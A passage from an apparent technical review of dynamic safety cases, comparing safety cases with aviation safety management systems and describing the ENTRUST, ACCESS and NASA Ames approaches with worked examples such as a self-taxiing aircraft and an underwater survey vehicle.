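| Assurance variables | Stand for the gaps in knowledge | Average number of aircraft; share that the radar detects in time |
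| Monitors | Turn the variables into values at set intervals | An hourly update of the 24-hour traffic average |
| Update rules | Link a condition to a change or a task | Delete the subclaim when the average reaches five |

The slides also contain a compact formula that appears to define a monitor:

(AVar* → EnumVal | ContinuousVal) × Period

AVar* means any number of assurance variables. The monitor converts them into a value from a fixed list, such as "quiet" or "busy", or a number on a continuous scale, such as 2.1 aircraft, and the period determines how often. These outputs are more flexible than a ConSert's conditions, which can only be true or false, although an update rule still needs a threshold to act on a number.

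The argument has to be formal because software must find every element that depends on an assumption. In a conventional report, the sentence about light traffic might be on page 12 and a calculation that relies on it on page 90, with nothing to connect them. Habli cites Denney and Pai's 2014 work on querying arguments automatically, the kind of search the first rule relies on.

The search can find only the links that engineers have recorded. Suppose the radar operator followed two aircraft at a time during the tests. With eight in the area, the operator might notice some too late, so heavier traffic would undermine the radar subclaim as well. If nobody had linked the traffic assumption to that subclaim, the first rule would leave the subclaim in place, and the argument would look less damaged than it was.

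### What the paper left open

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* is a proposal and reports no trial. According to its abstract, it uses an aviation example to motivate the approach, then identifies the elements needed to "move towards a formalization". It therefore provides no evidence that a dynamic safety case would reveal a problem sooner than an annual review by competent engineers, or that the benefit would justify the cost of building the monitors. This is normal for a four-page paper on a new idea, but such evidence has been slow to follow. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still found practical applications scarce and existing frameworks unclear about particular industries. They try to fill the gap by applying the approach to cobots, robots that work alongside people.

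Denney and colleagues also had no settled method for calculating confidence. In 2011 and 2012 they had modelled it with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams showing how the probabilities of uncertain quantities depend on one another. These networks need many starting probabilities, like the 90% for the radar, and engineers often have to set them by judgement. If the radar example had started at 70%, the same three misses would have lowered confidence to 40%. In 2023, Denney and colleagues used traffic-light colours to show confidence and listed two mathematical theories of uncertain evidence as alternatives. Researchers have since tried several numerical methods.

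They also didn't explain how to choose which deficits to monitor. A large safety case could have hundreds, and Habli leaves open how to find the most important subset. The drone example shows why this is hard even with two. Normally there are 0.04 encounters per hour and the radar misses 5% of aircraft, so an encounter without a timely warning happens about once in 500 flight hours. That rises to once in 125 hours if traffic grows from two aircraft to eight, or if the radar's detection rate falls from 95% to 80%. The two deficits matter equally by this measure, so choosing between them depends on how likely each change is and how much effort it takes to detect. If both changes happen together, the rate is about once in 31 hours, which an engineer who ranked the deficits one at a time could miss.

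Rewriting an argument is harder than deleting part of it. Habli asks whether rewriting requires a new theory of "argument refactoring" (systematic ways to restructure an argument) and whether software could derive update rules from data. Eight years after the paper, Denney and colleagues still listed defining the update process among their next steps.

### Hazards that nobody has thought of

A dynamic safety case monitors only the gaps that engineers have identified. One objection is that the worst accidents may come from "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody has thought of, so no variable measures them. If a balloon drifts into the drone's path and the safety case considers only aircraft, the traffic average will stay at two until the collision.

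Habli replies that, according to almost all theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists, but it may be hard to find, complicated to analyse or a low priority. On this view, most unknown unknowns are unknown only to the people who maintain the safety case. For example, a fisherman may have seen balloons over the ice every summer, or a weather station may publish its balloon launch times.

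Some of the accidents and incidents behind earlier proposals support him. The Nimrod's fire hazard was already in the project's records, and the Boeing 777 near Perth carried a record of its failed accelerometer. In both cases, people needed to connect an existing record to a decision rather than discover a new hazard.

But the examples also show how much the reply depends on what people do with the information. An update rule could have created an urgent task for the Nimrod's fire hazard, but a project team willing to sign off open hazards might have closed the task just as casually. Monitoring can help when information is hard to find, and software can help when it is complicated to analyse, but neither does much when an organisation gives the information low priority.

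Hindsight also makes accidents look less surprising than they were. Investigators know which record mattered, but engineers before an accident have to pick it out from thousands that lead to nothing. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 incident reports a year and only one describes the start of a serious accident. A program that flags that report and 5% of the harmless ones would still give engineers about 50 false leads for every real one.

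The reply is weakest for systems that meet situations no one has recorded. *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* (Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge, 2023) lists unknown unknowns among the reasons existing assurance cases don't suit self-driving systems built with machine learning. A neural network may misread a combination of low sun, wet road and reflective clothing that never appeared in its training data or in any incident report. Engineers may have no information about such a combination until it first occurs. If that occurrence is harmless and someone records it, a dynamic safety case gives engineers a way to act on it before the combination occurs again.

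## Safety cases and safety management systems compared

When Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the dynamic safety case in 2015, aviation regulators already relied on safety management systems (SMSs) for collecting operational data and acting on them. An SMS is an organisation's policies and procedures for finding, controlling and tracking safety risk. It consists mostly of activities such as holding investigations and approving budgets, whereas a safety case is an argument about a particular system. Both are supposed to keep a system safe throughout its life, so why would an airline with one need the other?

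### What an SMS does

*Safety Management Systems* (2025), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, sets requirements for the safety management systems (SMSs) of airlines, charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers. It defines an SMS as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach" to managing safety risk and making sure that risk controls work.

The work starts with risk management. An operator describes its system and surroundings, identifies hazards, and assesses how likely and how severe their effects would be. It then chooses controls and, before introducing a control, must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with that control in place. The operator repeats this for every new or revised system and every new procedure.

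The operator then checks that the controls work in operation, which the FAA calls safety assurance. It monitors its flights and their environment, audits its own processes and investigates incidents. It also runs a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. If these checks reveal a new hazard or an ineffective control, the operator has to go back to risk management.

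The FAA also requires each operator to name an "accountable executive", who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. The operator must state which levels of management may accept a risk.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, has a similar framework. *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extended its safety management system (SMS) requirements to certified heliports and to operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, starting on 26 November 2026. Countries can depart from these standards if they notify ICAO.

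### The case for relying on the SMS

One argument for the SMS is that it already exists. US airlines had to bring theirs into line with the current rule by May 2025, and existing charter operators and manufacturers have until May 2027. A separate dynamic safety case would need its own staff and data, and somebody would still have to act on its warnings. In the earlier example of a drone over sea ice, neither of Habli's sample rules could ground the drone, whereas an accountable executive can ground it and can also pay for a better radar.

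An SMS also covers the whole organisation, whereas a safety case covers a system and the uses its engineers have considered. Accidents may also start with a rushed training course or an overworked maintenance contractor. A mechanic who notices that the night shift is exhausted can report it through the SMS even if the safety case contains no claim about tiredness. Habli argued that information about most supposedly unknown hazards exists somewhere. If he is right, a confidential reporting system may find more of them than another monitor would.

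### The case for the safety case

An SMS doesn't have to contain an explanation of why each control was good enough. Under the US rule, operators must keep the results of a risk assessment for as long as the control remains relevant, and the results of safety assurance for at least five years, but they don't have to write out an argument connecting those results. Someone who reads six years later that a risk was "acceptable with automatic handover" may not be able to tell how often the handover could fail before the risk became unacceptable.

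NASA now buys launches from companies whose design work it doesn't oversee. *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes that NASA state how safe a launch must be and leave the company to show that it has met that level. The paper argues that processes such as problem reporting matter only as far as they support such objectives. A company may log and close every problem on time without showing that its rocket is safe enough.

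A good overall measure of safety is also hard to choose. ICAO used to require each country to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation system. Amendment 2 replaced this with more basic requirements, partly because countries had found it difficult to establish such a level. A limit on how often one safeguard may fail is easier to justify, because engineers can derive it from the argument that relies on that safeguard.

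### A rise in failed handovers

If the neural network on the self-taxiing aircraft becomes unreliable, the automatic controller is supposed to stop using the network's estimates and hand over to a backup. Denney and Pai set a limit of two failed handovers in ten taxi operations at dusk, on a wet runway, in low visibility. They then suppose that the operator delays the handover so that aircraft spend less time on the runway, and that the handover fails in four of the next ten operations.

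Suppose that no aircraft has left the runway so far, and that engineers tested the aircraft's last-resort emergency brake only from positions within 2 metres of the centreline. The people and decisions in the rest of this example are also illustrative.

**With only an SMS**, the airline probably finds out from a technician, who reports that the handover was late again. Investigators discover the delayed setting, and a manager can have the old one restored that afternoon. A well-run SMS would have prevented the problem by having the airline assess the change before making it. But whoever changed the setting may have skipped that assessment because they saw the change as a small adjustment to save time.

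The manager still has to decide whether four failures in ten is too many. If the airline measures safety by counting aircraft that leave the runway, the count is zero, and the manager may reasonably decide to keep the new setting. The airline could also overlook how the setting affects the brake. A later handover can leave the aircraft more than 2 metres from the centreline when the brake comes on, and nobody has tested the brake at that distance. This would not appear in any incident report, because the brake has not failed.

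**With only a safety case**, the outcome depends on whether anyone counts the failed handovers. In a static case nobody does, so the claim that at most two handovers in ten fail stays in the document and nothing happens. In a dynamic case, the fourth failure is well over the limit, so the claim turns red and an engineer receives an urgent task. If the engineers recorded that the brake tests assumed a timely handover, a search also finds the claim about the brake.

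However, the engineer may work for the manufacturer and have no authority over the airline's schedule. The argument doesn't show that the airline changed the setting, so the engineer might spend a week looking for a software fault while the aircraft keep taxiing. A safety case would also miss a hazard outside its argument. If tug drivers started taking a short cut across the runway, no claim would turn red, but a worried driver could report it through an SMS.

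**With both**, a manager at the airline receives the report that the limit was breached and suspends automatic taxiing in those conditions. Investigators find the delayed setting and learn from the safety case that they also need to examine the brake. The US rule requires the airline to tell any other organisation that could help deal with the hazard, so it informs the manufacturer. The airline can then restore the old setting, or the manufacturer can test the brake from further out and revise the argument to allow a later handover. A manager with the authority to accept the remaining risk approves the result.

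The combined arrangement still depends on people counting honestly. After the change, the airline's staff might count a handover as failed only if it misses the new, later deadline. The number of recorded failures would drop, perhaps below the limit, with no change in how the aircraft behave. Denney and Pai therefore insist that the operator keep the original definition of a failure even after changing the safeguard. The combined arrangement would also miss a problem that nobody measures or reports.

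### Combining them in practice

In the UK, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require an operator to demonstrate in its safety case that its management system is adequate to ensure compliance with the law and satisfactory control of contractors. The operator must also show that it has adequate arrangements for auditing the system. For production installations, the schedules to the Regulations require an adequate description of the system, whose contents must include the management of change and the monitoring of performance.

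This makes the management system part of the argument. If an oil company's procedure for approving changes stops working, its safety case loses some of its support, even if all the valves and alarms still work. But the operator only has to include what it can reasonably address when it submits the case. The description of the management system can therefore become outdated like any other part of the safety case, and a regulator might keep relying on a description of a safety department that has since lost half its staff.

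The UK Ministry of Defence goes further and treats the safety case as "the basis for the management of safety". Its project teams use the safety case to qualify both the equipment and the safety management system that will support it in service.

Regulators of driverless vehicles have recently chosen to require both a safety case and a safety management system (SMS). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited SMS and keep monitoring their vehicles' performance on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft also requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. In a meeting report on the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting is recorded as saying that the rules relied more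 on the SMS, monitoring and safety case than on strict tests with pass marks.

The UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, but one of the two legal versions was not yet final that December. A United Nations (2026) notice gave countries six months from its publication in mid-2026 to block that version. It is too early to know whether manufacturers will link their road data to particular claims or keep the two in separate files.

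### The NASA Ames proposal

Denney and Pai's group proposed connecting safety cases and safety management systems (SMS) more closely. In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues describe an "operational SMS" as a collection of indicators, each associated with a part of the safety case. An indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and a period, such as no more than two failed handovers in ten taxi operations. It can apply to a claim, an assumption, a requirement, a piece of evidence, a safeguard or an event that could lead to an accident.

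The slides also suggest what managers should do when the measurements change, assuming the authority has set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of accident.

| What the data show | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Causes and safeguards perform as expected or better, and the risk has not risen | Treat the risk assessment as confirmed; the design may be more cautious than necessary |
| Causes and safeguards perform as expected or better, but the risk has risen within the maximum | Treat the design as incomplete |
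| Some safeguards underperform, and the risk has risen within the maximum | Improve those safeguards and reconsider the safety targets |
| Some safeguards underperform, and the risk exceeds the maximum | Stop operating, reassess the risk and add safeguards or redesign |

In the second row, the risk goes up even though every known cause and safeguard is behaving as planned, so the engineers have probably left something out of their analysis. The indicators can't identify the missing hazard, but they can give the airline a reason to look for it in its confidential reports.

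The name "operational SMS" is a little misleading, because it refers to a collection of indicators that is better understood as a data link between an existing SMS and a safety case. The slides quote the FAA's definition of an SMS as an approach for a whole organisation, but a collection of indicators has no accountable executive, training programme or budget. Denney and Pai acknowledged in 2024 that users of their framework would have to fit it into the existing SMS and think carefully about who does what. They had only a preliminary software version, which could import data from simulations or sensors and showed each indicator in green or red.

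### Paperwork and duplicated effort

The Nimrod Review's complaint about "paper safety" also applies to an SMS. An executive can sign the safety policy, employees can attend the training, and auditors can find every form in its folder while four in ten handovers are failing. Offshore auditors must be independent enough of the management system to be objective, but they may work for the operator. An auditor who does will know the installation well, but may find it awkward to tell a colleague that the system doesn't work.

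Defenders of the SMS can reply that auditing is only one part of it. The US rule also requires operators to evaluate whether their controls are effective, and employees can use the confidential reporting system to contradict a favorable audit. Any company that holds both the type certificate (the approval of a design) and the production certificate for the same product must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. ICAO's Amendment 2 requires countries to monitor the safety performance of airlines and other providers as well as assess their SMS. Previously, ICAO had only recommended a review of performance. These measures are sensible, but they work only if inspectors ask about results and employees believe that the reports are confidential.

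Defenders of the safety case can say that a written argument gives auditors something more useful to check. Auditors can compare the latest count of failed handovers with the claim, instead of asking whether a meeting took place. But people may then start manipulating the count, for instance by changing the definition of a failure.

Using both a safety case and an SMS can also duplicate work. An airline might keep one list of hazards for its SMS while the manufacturer keeps another for the safety case, and the two lists can become inconsistent. ICAO allows organisations to combine their SMS with other management systems, and to use a single SMS for several kinds of approved activity. Denney and Pai's version of a safety case includes a hazard log, so an organisation could in principle keep one log for both. This is harder when the airline and the manufacturer are separate companies that may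 not want to share all their data.

Sharing records would not remove the work of making and evaluating the argument. Dezfuli and colleagues concede that their approach puts a greater burden on the company, which has to justify its methods, and on the customer, who has to evaluate them. This work is easier to defend for a fleet of self-taxiing aircraft than for a very small operator. The FAA already exempts organisations from several SMS requirements, including the confidential system for reporting hazards to management, if a single pilot does all the necessary work.

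## 2009 to 2018: Models at runtime and assurance cases completed in operation

When handovers start to fail on a self-taxiing aircraft, the airline can suspend taxiing while engineers look for the cause. A robot surveying the ocean may be out of contact with its operators and have only seconds to respond to a fault. Self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings or structure when conditions change, can respond that quickly. But each change takes the system out of the configuration that its engineers argued was safe. In 2017 researchers published ENTRUST, a method in which the system verifies each new configuration and adds the results to its own assurance case.

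### Keeping a model in step with the system

Software needs an accurate, current description of a system to choose a safe configuration for it. A model at runtime, a term in use by 2009, is a model that software keeps consistent with a running system and uses to analyse or change that system. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* calls the link between model and system a causal connection. The connection can be descriptive, meaning that a change in the system changes the model. For example, if a sensor slows from four readings a second to one, the software updates the rate in the model. The connection can also be prescriptive, so that marking a sensor as "on" in the model switches the real sensor on.

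The analysis is attractive mainly because, like the runtime checks Rushby proposed, it has to cover only the current situation and perhaps a few that might follow. If each of three sensors could run at 50 different rates, engineers would have to consider 125,000 combinations before deployment, but in operation monitors supply the actual rates.

But the model can stop matching the system. Bennaceur, France and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms for Leveraging Models at Runtime in Self-Adaptive Software*, point out that deleting a component from a model takes one step, while removing it from the system means finding, stopping and uninstalling it, then cleaning up. If that process fails halfway, the model no longer describes the actual system. The level of detail is also a compromise, because a detailed model can produce more data than the software can process in time, while a simple one may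 leave out the cause of a problem.

### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Most self-adaptive systems use a loop from IBM's research on computers that manage themselves. A monitor collects data about the system and its surroundings. An analyser decides whether the system needs to change, a planner works out the steps, and an executor carries them out. All four share a store of knowledge, which can include the models at runtime.

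Engineers can write rules for the loop to follow, such as "if sensor 3 fails, switch on sensor 1". Rules run quickly and can be tested before deployment, but a complicated system needs too many of them. Engineers can instead specify goals and have the software search for a configuration that meets them. This covers situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but the search takes time while the system is running. Bennaceur and colleagues warn that the formal methods used during design are often too slow to use at runtime. Speed therefore matters for ENTRUST, which uses a formal search.

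### The seven stages of ENTRUST

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST as the first complete method for building self-adaptive software together with its assurance case. The work appeared in a journal in 2018. The team included Tim Kelly, who had worked on maintaining safety cases, and Ibrahim Habli, who had worked on the 2015 proposal.

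Engineers carry out the first five stages before the system starts to adapt:

1. They model the controller, which runs the loop, and the system it controls. The second model has gaps, such as sensor rates that nobody can know in advance.
2. They verify the model of the controller.
3. They take a general argument pattern for self-adaptive software, written in GSN, and fill in the parts they already have evidence for.
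4. They assemble the controller.
5. They install the system and start it in an initial configuration.

The running system then repeats the last two stages without human help:

6. It monitors itself, fills the gaps in its model and changes its configuration if necessary.
7. It completes the argument with the results that justify the new configuration.

For stage 2, the team used UPPAAL, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The team used it to check nine general properties, for example that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes. The controller then runs directly from the verified model, so engineers don't have to translate the model into code and show that the translation is correct.

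### An underwater vehicle loses a sensor

The main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water, such as its temperature or salinity. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and set the vehicle's speed. A faster vehicle finishes sooner but has less time to take measurements along each stretch, and speed also affects how many of them are accurate. The controller has to meet three requirements:

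- **R1**: the vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- **R2**: the sensors use no more than 120 joules every 10 metres.
- **R3**: among the configurations that meet R1 and R2, the vehicle uses the one with the lowest cost.

The cost is

w₁E + w₂ / v

where E is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres, in joules, and v is the speed in metres per second. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the relative importance of saving energy and saving time. In the example they are 1 and 200. There is also a failsafe requirement, R4. If the controller can't find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, the vehicle must stop.

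| Sensor | Measurements per second | Energy per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.0 J |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 J |
| 3 | 4 | 2.1 J |

The vehicle starts with sensors 2 and 3 switched on and a speed of 2.8 metres per second. It covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds and takes about 29 measurements, so it meets R1 if at least 70% of them are accurate.

Then sensor 3 slows to one measurement a second. The two sensors now take about 18 measurements every 10 metres, which would be too few even if all of them were accurate. The monitor detects the new rate and updates the model. The analyser evaluates 147 configurations, combining 21 speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second with each of the seven ways to have at least one sensor on.

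For each configuration, a program called PRISM calculates the expected energy use and number of accurate measurements. It works from a Markov chain, a model in which each sensor moves between states, such as taking an accurate or an inaccurate measurement, at given rates and probabilities. The analyser discards every configuration that fails R1 or R2. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest cost, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

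This result can be checked roughly by hand. At the new speed, 10 metres take about 3.1 seconds, so the two sensors take about 28 measurements, of which about 71% must be accurate. The measurements use about 77 joules and switching sensors adds at most 19, so the total is well below 120. The vehicle might also have met R1 by keeping sensors 2 and 3 and slowing down, but at five measurements a second it could travel no faster than 2.5 metres per second, even with perfect accuracy, and the cost formula penalises slow travel.

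The planner then puts the steps in order. The executor switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and finally raises the speed, so the vehicle doesn't speed up until the replacement sensor is on.

PRISM's figure for R1 is an average, so a configuration that averages 21 accurate measurements passes even though the vehicle will take fewer than 20 on some stretches. That is probably good enough for a survey, but engineers would need a different formula for a requirement that must hold every time.

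### Completing the argument

The top claim of the ENTRUST argument is that the system satisfies its requirements at all times. Two subclaims support it: the current configuration satisfies the requirements, and the controller will plan and carry out a suitable reconfiguration if something changes. Each requirement has its own branch in the argument.

Engineers can complete the branch for R4 before the vehicle enters the water, because they can use UPPAAL to show that the controller selects zero speed whenever its analysis takes longer than 2 seconds. The branches for R1 to R3 contain blanks for evidence that depends on how the sensors are performing. When sensor 3 slows down, the software enters the new configuration in the argument and fills the blanks with PRISM's results. It does the same after every later change.

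The system stores each version, so an auditor can look up why the vehicle was using sensors 1 and 2 on a particular afternoon. Calinescu and colleagues also suggest that people could use the completed argument to approve major changes before they happen. This would suit systems under close supervision, but not a vehicle that can't contact its operators.

"At all times" is too strong for R1. After sensor 3 slows down, the vehicle may continue for up to 2 seconds before it changes its configuration or stops. At 2.8 metres per second, it would travel 5.6 metres while taking measurements too slowly. The stored argument also still describes the old configuration until stage 7 is complete.

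### Tests on two simulated systems

The team simulated 2,100 seconds of the vehicle's operation and made its sensors degrade and recover. The table shows what the controller chose and how many accurate measurements the vehicle would have taken if it had kept its original settings.

| Change | New configuration | Accurate measurements per 10 m without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 degrades | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s | 13 |
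| Sensor 2 degrades | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 degrade | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s | 7 |

A different fixed configuration would not have solved the problem. Keeping all three sensors on would have met R1 but used too much energy throughout. The team also tried vehicles with three to six sensors, running 30 experiments for each number of sensors with random weights and energy figures. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

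The second system was a prototype for foreign exchange trading. It could choose between two suppliers for each of six online services, which gives 64 configurations. Each transaction had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than 5 seconds. If the controller couldn't find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds, the system skipped the order so that it wouldn't trade on out-of-date prices.

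On a laptop, checking the controller before deployment took several minutes for a typical property and less than 12 minutes for the slowest. In operation, PRISM took less than 1.5 seconds to check the vehicle's 147 configurations and less than 2 seconds to check the trading system's 64 configurations.

These times are already close to the 2-second limit, and they increase exponentially with the size of the system. A vehicle with six sensors and the same 21 speeds would have 1,323 configurations. At 10 milliseconds each, roughly the time for the smaller vehicle, the search would take about 13 seconds. A trading system with five suppliers for each service would have 15,625 configurations and need nearly eight minutes at 30 milliseconds each. Calinescu and colleagues therefore consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They expect faster methods, such as saving earlier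 results and checking likely configurations in advance, to let it handle more. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, these two techniques often made the choice more than ten times faster.

The experiments are good evidence that the controller chooses correctly when its model is accurate. They are weaker evidence for the assurance cases, because the same researchers designed the argument and judged whether it was convincing. The researchers acknowledge that ENTRUST had not been through the real-world trials that would be needed before approaching a regulator.

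### ENTRUST and the 2015 proposal compared

ENTRUST automates three of Habli's four steps, namely monitoring, analysis and response. It leaves the first step to the engineers, who decide in stage 1 what the monitor will measure. Unlike Habli's two sample rules, ENTRUST's controller also acts on the system itself and can stop a vehicle or switch its sensors within seconds.

However, ENTRUST can change the argument in fewer ways than the 2015 proposal allowed. It fills in the blanks of a pattern that engineers fixed in advance, while an update rule in the 2015 proposal could also delete a branch or prompt an engineer to reconsider one. If the underwater vehicle kept getting caught in fishing nets, ENTRUST would still produce complete arguments about measurements, energy and cost, because none of the vehicle's four requirements covers nets. Someone following the 2015 approach could add a claim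 about nets and supporting evidence, but would first have to learn about the problem.

A fixed pattern is easier to approve because an authority can examine it once, together with the methods that fill it in, and know the structure of every argument the system will later produce. Calinescu and colleagues say that ENTRUST satisfies the principles of *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, including "updatability". The claim about updatability is true only if updating means supplying new evidence and need not include revising the reasoning.

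ENTRUST is also more flexible than a ConSert, which selects from guarantees that engineers worked out beforehand. With ENTRUST, the vehicle's engineers do not have to check the combination of sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, because the software verifies it when needed.

### Relying on the model and the controller

The verification results are only as reliable as the model. In the underwater example, the monitor tracks only how often the sensors take measurements. If algae grew over sensor 3 and made half its readings wrong, it could still take four a second. The monitor would detect no change, and the argument would still rely on a favourable result for R1 that was no longer true. Software can also estimate accuracy from operational data, but engineers have to realise that accuracy might change.

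The controller and its tools also need to be trustworthy. UPPAAL verified the controller's model, but the program that runs the model has only been tested. The argument for trusting UPPAAL and PRISM relies mainly on their long record of use. A mistake in PRISM could be serious because the same calculation both selects the configuration and provides the evidence that it is acceptable.

ENTRUST also assumes that the rest of the vehicle works correctly and that its requirements are the right ones, and leaves both to separate assurance work. If the controller orders sensor 1 to switch on but a relay sticks, the argument will describe a configuration that the vehicle isn't in. Bennaceur and colleagues had warned about this kind of failed adaptation.

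### ACCESS: checking the case without controlling the system

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a seven-step method that keeps evaluation of the assurance case separate from control of the system. Kelly and Habli also contributed to it. Engineers link claims to the files that support them, such as design models, spreadsheets of component failures and mathematical proofs. When a file changes, software can recheck it and mark any evidence that no longer holds. In the last two steps, both optional, engineers connect parts of the case to live data, and software evaluates those parts during operation.

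The example is a different underwater vehicle, which works in an enclosed pond and must avoid collisions and splashes. One claim in its assurance case is that its obstacle data stay within a specified range. Every 50 milliseconds, software checks six values, including the obstacle's distance, depth and speed. If one is out of range, the software marks that part of the assurance case as invalid. The vehicle can use the result to stop, but the checking software must never take control of the vehicle.

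This separation avoids ENTRUST's reliance on one calculation for both the decision and the evidence. The check is basic, though. It would detect a faulty sensor that reported an obstacle at an impossible distance, but not one that reported 20 metres when the true distance was 5. Wei and colleagues tested it only with simulated data, because the vehicle wasn't ready for operational trials.

They also timed three engineers who used ACCESS to develop a power supply unit. The first five steps took 505 minutes by hand, 185 with general modelling tools and 83 with the team's own software. Only one engineer used each approach, so some of the difference may be due to the person rather than the tools.

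Evaluating a whole case is much slower than checking six numbers. A set of models with 109 elements took 0.1 seconds to evaluate, twice the 50-millisecond interval, and the largest set from the team's own projects, with 5,689 elements, took 4.1 seconds. Engineers therefore have to choose which parts of a large case to check continuously.

### The 2025 framework for continuous assurance

ENTRUST is of little use when engineers change the system, for example by installing new software. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers such changes as well as design and operation. Engineers attach notes to the goals in a GSN argument. A note might specify a condition to monitor, a minimum level of confidence such as 0.95, or the estimated cost of replacing the evidence. If a monitored condition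 fails or confidence falls below the minimum, software reopens the goal.

After an update or a persistent alert, engineers would classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first based on cost and importance to safety. Software could rerun the less demanding analyses, and people would handle the difficult ones. This process resembles Kelly and McDermid's procedure for tracing and repairing damage, but automates more of the work.

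So far the team has built only the design stage, leaving monitoring and the handling of later changes for future work. Their software reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, then regenerates the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still add the notes about monitoring by hand.

The example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site and should slow down, by entering "Caution mode", when radiation reaches a warning level. One property in the paper is described as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers this mode. The formula is

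P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

F means "at some point", rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, and sw = 1 means Caution mode. The formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during a warning at some point. A robot that ignored the first warning and switched to Caution mode at the second would satisfy it. Even if PRISM checked this formula correctly and the software copied the result into the argument without error, the evidence would not support the claim. Regenerating the argument automatically doesn't compare the formula with the English sentence, so someone has to do that.

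## 2020 to 2024: Measuring drift from the approved risk

When a monitor shows that a claim has failed, the operator knows that part of the safety case is wrong, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. This was the problem for the manager who had to decide whether four failed handovers in ten was too many. From 2020, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed ways to measure the change in risk, using the self-taxiing aircraft as their example. In 2024, Denney and Pai showed how to compare a system's current risk with the level an authority originally approved.

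### Practical drift

Practical drift is a gradual rise in operational risk as people relax safeguards without visible harm. It often begins with a reasonable trade-off. When the airline delays the handover to save time on the runway and no accident follows, the later handover becomes normal, and the next relaxation starts from there. Denney and Pai stress that nobody is trying to undermine safety. They compare drift to drivers keeping up with speeding traffic, which isn't always unsafe but generally raises the risk.

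Bob Baron, an aviation safety consultant, describes a real case at an airline where lax shift turnovers had become normal, even though the airline had procedures for doing them safely. The airline tried to return to those procedures immediately after an accident.

An accident-free record is weak evidence that risk has not drifted, because accidents can be rare even when the risk has risen a lot. In Denney and Pai's example, the chance of an aircraft leaving the side of the runway eventually rises from the approved 1.6 per 100,000 taxi operations to 24. At the higher risk, an airline would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without this happening, compared with 98% at the approved risk.

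Denney and Pai distinguish two kinds of drift. Practical drift comes from changes within the system, such as a later handover. The other kind comes from changes in the system's environment, such as a build-up of tyre rubber over the centreline. Both can raise the risk, but the airline would deal with them differently.

### Confidence during a taxi run

The group's earlier work was mostly about what happens during a single mission. In a 2020 article in the magazine *Computer*, Denney and colleagues introduced dynamic assurance cases as a general framework for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. In a paper from the same year, Asaadi and colleagues showed how part of the framework worked on the taxiing aircraft.

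They built a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayesian belief network that also tracks how quantities change over time. It uses the camera image, the neural network's estimates and a detector for unusual images to calculate how likely the aircraft is to be in each of nine bands across the runway. Seven of the bands lie within 2 metres of the centreline, and their probabilities add up to the confidence that the aircraft is where it should be. The model also forecasts about two seconds ahead.

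If the model gives a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft is 2 metres or more from the line, the claim that it is taxiing safely no longer holds. Software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The group and its industrial partners chose 30% to limit the risk of running off the runway without stopping the aircraft too often.

Asaadi and colleagues tested the Bayesian model in a flight simulator. One version of the neural network had trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm, the Bayesian model identified 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the line, while the network's own estimates revealed only 1%. The model also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the model identified four fifths of the violations, and the network's estimates revealed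 one fifth. With a different neural network, the model made no errors in any of three test conditions.

A model like this can stop an aircraft in time, but it doesn't show whether handovers across a fleet have become less reliable over several months. To detect that, engineers have to collect results from many missions and update the risk assessment between missions.

### The bow-tie diagram

Denney and Pai calculate the risk from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how several threats can lead to one hazard, how that hazard can lead to several kinds of harm, and which safeguards stand in the way. Their example covers an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind.

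| Part of the diagram | What it represents | In the taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
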